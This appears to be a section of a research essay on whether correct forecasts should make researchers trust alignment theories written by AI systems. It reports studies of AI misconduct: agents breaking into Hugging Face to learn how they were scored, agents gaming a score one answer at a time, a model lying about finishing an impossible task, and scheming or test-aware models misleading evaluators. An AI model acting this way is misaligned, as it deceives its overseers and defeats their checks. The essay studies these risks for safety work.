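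Two studies from late 2026 tested much stronger models, though neither compared them with experts. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a machine-learning program. The tasks came from old public competitions, but the researchers had newly run the experiments, so the models were unlikely to have seen the results. Across 269 changes, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.49). R² was 0.94 for one task and 0.39 for another, so a good record in one area is a limited guide to the next, even within machine learning.

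Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took 1,459 questions from the registered plans of 36 studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments. On the 862 questions whose results came out after its training data ended, GPT-6 Astra had a typical error of 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how widely an outcome varies). Always guessing the average effect in the other studies would have given a typical error of 0.082. For five of the six models tested, the ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. Their stated uncertainty was therefore fairly accurate, unlike that of the older models that Sehwag and colleagues tested on different questions.

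*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that giving models knowledge from past experiments in the same setting clearly improved how they ranked new ones. This knowledge makes a forecast more useful, but Pizzochero and Ratti would say that it also makes the new results more familiar, and a correct forecast less of a prediction.

### When the outcome was not hidden

Researchers often test models on events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones is slow. The outcome may then be in the training data, even if not as an answer to the question. For example, a model could learn the result of an experiment from a later paper that builds on it.

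*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a slight leak of information about the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose a model without leaked information would give a probability of 0.6 to an event that happened. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast error, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, so this forecast scores 0.4², or 0.16. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

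Researchers often test for leakage, where a model has already seen the answers, by checking whether it does better on events from before its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie found that this check can't separate leakage from legitimate background knowledge, since a model also has more information about the period near the end of its training. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their training data ended, and four still did better on the earlier ones, which the check would count as leakage. They recommend looking for a sudden jump in error at the date the training data end, or comparing the model with another that can't have seen the outcomes.

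Vivalt also gave the models no access to the web, excluded studies whose results had appeared earlier in talks or abstracts, and asked the models to report any result they remembered. When she repeated the analysis without the studies the models had forecast best, the models still beat the simple averages. This makes it unlikely that leakage explains her main result, though she accepts she can't rule it out.

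Web search creates another leak. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested search services that were supposed to return only pages from before the outcome, and every one let some later information through. Always answering 50 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. With two of these services, the model Gemini scored 0.137 and 0.080, better than even a prediction market achieved with information collected live.

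An AI agent may also look for information that its evaluators meant to withhold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If a forecaster can access the answers or the scoring program, a dated record does not guarantee that its forecasts were predictions.

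### When the record was selected

A theory's record can also mislead by chance, even when every outcome was properly hidden. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 theories at random, and each makes ten independent forecasts with an even chance of being right. Each theory has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one will have a perfect record. If the theories succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one perfect record is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62 per cent.

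As with the crowd guessing coin tosses, how much to trust a theory with a perfect record depends on how many of the theories were true. If ten of the 1,000 were true and always forecast correctly, about 11 would have perfect records, and ten of those would be true. If only one were true, a theory with a perfect record would be about as likely to be true as false. Evaluators can separate the true theories from the lucky ones more reliably by testing those with perfect records on ten more forecasts, which a random theory would again get all right only once in 1,024 tries.

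Theories from the same model may not be independent, because they may share an assumption. In the extreme case, all 1,000 make the same ten forecasts. A perfect record is then very unlikely, but if one theory has one, they all do, so their agreement would be no better evidence than a single success.

AI agents can select among analyses of data as easily as among theories. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that assigning agents different personas made them draw different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, instead of the expected rate of about 5 per cent. In another trial, one agent tried to limit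 its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result was significant.

Researchers can reset an AI agent and rerun it, which they can't do with a person. Gunsilius and colleagues reset each agent, gave it different parts of the data, and recorded whether it chose a given analysis more often when the result looked good. They used this to correct the reported significance, which brought the rate of false findings in their simulations down to nearly 5 per cent. Mayo wants evaluators to know how often a whole procedure would mislead them, and here they can estimate that rate by experiment. However, the correction covers only the agent's choices. If a researcher tries 50 different instructions and publishes the best result, rerunning the agent with the instruction that produced it won't reveal the other 49.

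## How far successful forecasts support alignment theories written by AI

Suppose an AI system proposes the theory that training a language model to admit its coding mistakes makes it honest about everything else. The system uses this theory to predict the results of ten experiments on current models, including how often a model trained this way will hide an error in a medical summary. Researchers record every forecast, keep the results from the system, and find that all ten forecasts are right. They must then decide whether to rely on the theory when they train a much more capable model.

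The forecasts are predictions by the usual definitions, since nobody knew the results, and the researchers have guarded against leakage and selection. But the experiments did not test whether the more capable model will be honest even when nobody can check what it reports, which is the claim the researchers want to use the theory to support. They also have to consider whether the AI that wrote the theory is honest.

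### Judging automated alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some research by whether a measured score improved. They evaluate what he calls normal science by asking whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new, testable predictions it makes. In conceptual research, no experiment or formal proof could settle the question in time, so people can only think and argue about it.

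The theory about honesty is normal science where it concerns present models. The claim about the more capable model is conceptual, because the researchers must judge it before they can test it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, since people have a good record of judging normal science and experiments on AI models are quick to run. He is less confident about conceptual research, where experts often still disagree, but he expects automated empirical work to help by testing ways for people to evaluate research they can't easily follow.

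He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because Bob could hardly have invented so much consistent detail. The alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were superintelligent. Maher and Barnes treated predictions as evidence about the process that produced a theory, and such evidence is most useful when readers can't follow the theory.

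Carlsmith suggests a way to extend trust from work people can check to work they can't. If they can check physics problems at the two easiest levels but not at the third, they can train an AI on the easiest problems and see whether its skill carries over to the second level. If it does, they have some reason to trust it at the third. He warns that this fails if the AI is scheming (roughly, secretly pursuing its own aims), because it could then manipulate the evidence. One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that companies can eventually measure AI capabilities by revenue, while alignment "can only be evaluated via potentially faulty human judgement". The objection is too strong for experiments on present models, but it fairly describes researchers' position when they have to decide about the next model.

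Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI involved is scheming. Training an AI on human approval discourages the errors reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. In most sciences, later work would expose the missed errors, but in alignment research people might deploy a misaligned system before that happens.

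Bowkis and colleagues also consider training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. They point out that this training can be no better than the tests. Likewise, a theory could correctly forecast the result of every honesty test because it describes what the tests measure, which may not be honesty.

### Results that people did not foresee

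The ten forecasts deserve more credit the harder the results were to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues describe a result that few people expected. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis and giving malicious advice.

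Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment a coincidental discovery. Evans, one of the researchers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory that predicted it. He and his colleagues also described the experiment to some people without telling them the result, and those people did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a report on follow-up experiments, calls this "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment". Betley and colleagues concluded that "we should not be surprised by our models in this way".

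If an AI-written theory had forecast that training a model on flawed code would make it behave badly in general, the result would have been strong evidence for the theory. It is weaker evidence for explanations devised afterwards. Evans suggests that a language model plays the part of an assistant, and that training on flawed code makes it play a generally bad one because that character is more familiar than an assistant who is malicious only when writing Python. This also explains why the bad behaviour mostly disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code, say for a class on computer security, but Evans already knew about that result when he gave the explanation. The results also give little support to a general expectation that training has strange side effects, because almost any surprising result would have fitted it. Popper made a similar complaint about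 the theories of Freud and Adler.

A forecast of such a result would also need to be exact. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* objected that the highest rates of bad behaviour came from questions or answer formats that the researchers had selected. One open model misbehaved in only 4 to 5 per cent of its answers, including its answers to preregistered questions. A forecast that "the model will sometimes misbehave" would be correct whether the rate was 4 per cent or 50 per cent.

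Researchers can also misjudge their own automated projects. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude, work on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The agents succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, and cheated in ways none of the researchers had foreseen. For example, some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was correct.

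Other results are much easier to forecast. In one set of 144 machine-learning experiments by Ning and colleagues, a language model was right about 63 per cent of the time when forecasting whether a change would help or harm. Always guessing that the change would help would have been right about as often. Ten correct forecasts of that kind would give little support to any theory.

### What the ten successes are evidence for

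By Maher's reasoning about reliable methods, a system that gets ten hard forecasts right is probably good at forecasting similar experiments, but it may not have a good theory. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past comparisons picked the better of two research ideas 77 per cent of the time. A system with this skill could forecast well and then attach a theory that had nothing to do with its success.

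The researchers can check whether the theory itself helps by giving it to a different forecaster. Ning and colleagues wrote a true explanation that improved a model's forecasts, whereas a false one raised its average error from 6.4 to 8.2 percentage points. If the theory about honesty doesn't improve other forecasters' predictions, the system's ten successes are evidence of its skill but give the theory little support.

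Hitchcock and Sober would ask whether the system had overfitted. New experiments help to rule out a theory that merely fits the noise in old ones, but experiments on present models can't reveal that a theory depends on a quirk they all share. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct labels, compared with 23 per cent for two researchers who spent a week adjusting earlier methods. Two methods that the agents found using chat data also worked on mathematics, but only one of them worked on coding. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

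On Worrall's account, it matters what a theory leaves open. Betley and colleagues concluded that the training data "must latently encode malicious intent" to make a model misbehave generally. Researchers can make every result fit this idea if they decide whether a dataset encodes malice only after seeing how the model turned out. Having other people rate the datasets beforehand would let the idea make real predictions. An AI-written theory may contain many terms that are this open to interpretation, and the researchers should settle how to apply them before the experiments begin.

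Mayo would ask how probable the ten successes would have been if the claim were false. They would have been very improbable if the training did not affect how honestly present models answer these tests, so the claim that it does has passed a severe test. But the ten experiments would have come out the same even if training that makes present models honest were going to fail on a more capable one. They have therefore not severely tested the claim that the training will work on a more capable model, which is what the researchers most need to know about.

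On Barnes's account, researchers could treat the system's confidence in its theory as evidence. He assumed that competent scientists seldom endorse a theory without good reasons, partly because they want credit if it succeeds. It's unclear how much evidence an AI system's endorsement provides, since agents given different personas have reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Researchers can at least ask the system for its confidence many times and compare the answers with how often it turns out to be right, but this works only for claims that they eventually learn are true or false.

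### Competence and candour

To see what a record of forecasts can and cannot establish, suppose the researchers assign a probability of 0.4 to the system being competent and candid, 0.5 to its being incompetent, and 0.1 to its being competent but misleading about claims that nobody can test. It might mislead them deliberately, or because its training rewarded conclusions that reviewers liked. This possibility is worth taking seriously. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given an impossible coding task, lied about having finished it in 29 per cent of samples.

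A competent author, candid or not, gets each forecast right with probability 0.9, and an incompetent author does with probability 0.5.

| Author | Probability before | Probability of ten successes | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and candid | 0.40 | 0.349 | 0.1395 | 0.80 |
| Competent but misleading | 0.10 | 0.349 | 0.0349 | 0.20 |
| Incompetent | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

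The successful forecasts almost rule out incompetence. But the odds that a competent author is candid rather than misleading remain 4 to 1, because both kinds forecast equally well. The probability that the author is misleading has doubled, since the researchers now know that it is competent enough to mislead them.

Suppose that untestable claims are true 90 per cent of the time if they come from a candid author, 10 per cent if they come from a misleading one and 50 per cent if they come from an incompetent one. The ten successes raise the probability of such a claim from 0.62 to 0.74. More successes can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is whether the author is candid or misleading, and successful forecasts don't help to settle that. The next testable forecast has a 0.90 probability of being right. In Maher's coin example, he could use earlier tosses to predict another toss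 of the same coin, but the researchers can't make the same inference from testable claims to untestable ones.

Other assumptions give different results:

| Change to the assumptions | Candid | Misleading | Incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Candour and slant start out equally probable, at 0.25 each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| An incompetent author gets each forecast right with probability 0.625 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.025 |
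| All ten forecasts succeed or fail together | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| A misleading author gets each forecast right with probability 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| A misleading author gets each forecast right with probability 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.002 |

One concern is that forecasts can succeed or fail together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same account of how models behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the model is not scheming.

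The most hopeful case is one in which misleading authors forecast less accurately than candid ones. If a misleading author gets only 80 per cent of its forecasts right, ten successes raise the odds that an author is candid rather than misleading from 4:1 to 13:1, and 20 successes raise them to 42:1. Misleading authors might forecast less accurately if their false claims were tied so closely to the rest of the theory that they made some of its testable forecasts wrong. A careful author could avoid this by keeping its false claims separate. Misleading authors might even forecast better than candid ones, if the most capable systems are the best at both forecasting and misleading people.

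### Which parts of the theory the tests reached

The theory about honesty claims that the training reduces false statements in tests, that it does so by making the model honest in general, and that the effect will last in a more capable model. The ten experiments tested the first claim well and the second to some extent, but did not test the third. Newton's theory had led astronomers to Neptune, but that success did not show them where the theory would fail, and they went on to look for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Bowkis and colleagues note that people can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models less capable than humans, and that the methods may not work beyond that level.

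Even the evidence about present models is weaker if the models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose a rival theory holds that the training makes a model honest only when it detects a test. If the model detects every test, both theories predict the same test results, so no number of successful forecasts can favour one over the other.

Tests can also fail to distinguish the two theories clearly when the model recognises only some of them. Suppose the theory about general honesty implies that a model answers honestly 95 per cent of the time, while the rival theory implies that it does so 95 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 60 per cent when it does not. If the model recognises 90 per cent of tests, the rival theory implies that about 92 per cent of its answers will be honest, which is hard to tell from 95. If it recognises only half of them, the figure falls to about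 78 per cent, and a single round of tests would probably show the difference.

An AI that designs experiments may unintentionally reveal to the tested model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which the tested model can read. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and that models may also detect clues too subtle for a human reviewer to notice. Researchers at Anthropic have developed a measure of how easily someone can distinguish transcripts of their automated audits from real use. Such a measure could help researchers find which of the ten successes came from tests that a model would probably have recognised as tests.

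### Proofs that a computer can check

An author's honesty doesn't matter when other people can fully check the result. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), he found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checks didn't depend on Claude's honesty or on how often it had been right before.

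Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis in trillions of cases, but mathematicians did not consider it settled, since a false conjecture can hold in a very large number of cases before it fails. The proof covers every case.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians stated it precisely long ago. It would be much harder for a proof that an AI system is honest. An author could define honesty in a way that leaves out the cases people care about, or assume something false about how the system will behave after training. A computer could confirm that the conclusion follows, but people would have to judge the definition and the assumptions.

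### The case for optimism

The best evidence that automated alignment research can succeed under new conditions comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, Claude agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best ones also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

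These successes have use-novelty, and the change in model size makes them more impressive than further successes on the same models. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. People would most want to rely on automated research in a situation close to this one, although here they could still check the results.

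Anthropic acknowledges that its tests are only proxies for misalignment in real use, that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark, and that nobody has tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because the model's reasoning still tends to show when it is trying to cheat, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

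Carlsmith gives broader reasons for hope. Automated researchers only need to match the best human experts to be extremely useful, and they may not need the long-term aims that would give them a motive to scheme. In 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. People can also study an AI system's internal workings and its behaviour in many situations far more thoroughly than they can study a human colleague's.

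Evidence of this kind could lower the probability of slant before any forecasts come in. If that probability started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the probability of candour rose by the difference, the probability of slant would be only 0.02 after ten successes. A claim that nobody can test would then have a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.74. The optimist's case therefore depends heavily on evidence about candour from other sources, after which good forecasts can show that the candid author is also competent.

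### Forecasts that would earn more

The researchers could make the next ten forecasts much more informative than the first ten. Outsiders should choose the experiments, run them and decide how to score the results, so that the AI system can't pick easy questions or influence the outcomes. They should also record every forecast and every version of the theory, including the failures, because a perfect record is weak evidence if it was selected from a thousand attempts.

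Researchers should also look for experiments on which rival theories disagree. The theory about general honesty implies that a model will stay honest as the tests become more realistic, whereas its rival implies that the model will become less honest. A forecast of no change would therefore be a real test of the theory. More tests of the old kind would favour neither theory, even if every forecast succeeded, because both theories predict the same results.

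The test conditions should be as different as possible from those the system knew about when it wrote the theory, including larger models and other companies' training methods. Using harder problems may not be enough. Wen and colleagues found that some of their agents' shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the harder test problems they had set aside. They recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets.

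None of this directly tests whether the system is candid about claims that nobody can check. One proposal from Bowkis and colleagues could help, which is to use tasks that only specialists can judge as a stand-in for tasks that nobody can judge. Carlsmith has a similar idea, in which physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to reproduce recent results in that field that neither they nor the AI has seen.

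Suppose the system makes ten claims to people who can't check them, and specialists then check them. If a candid system gets each claim right with a probability of 0.9 and a misleading one with a probability of 0.5, ten correct claims would raise the odds that the system is candid rather than misleading from 4 to 1 to about 1,400 to 1. But this works only if the system predicts that nobody will check. If it can detect that specialists will, a misleading system will answer as accurately as a candid one, and the odds will stay at 4 to 1.
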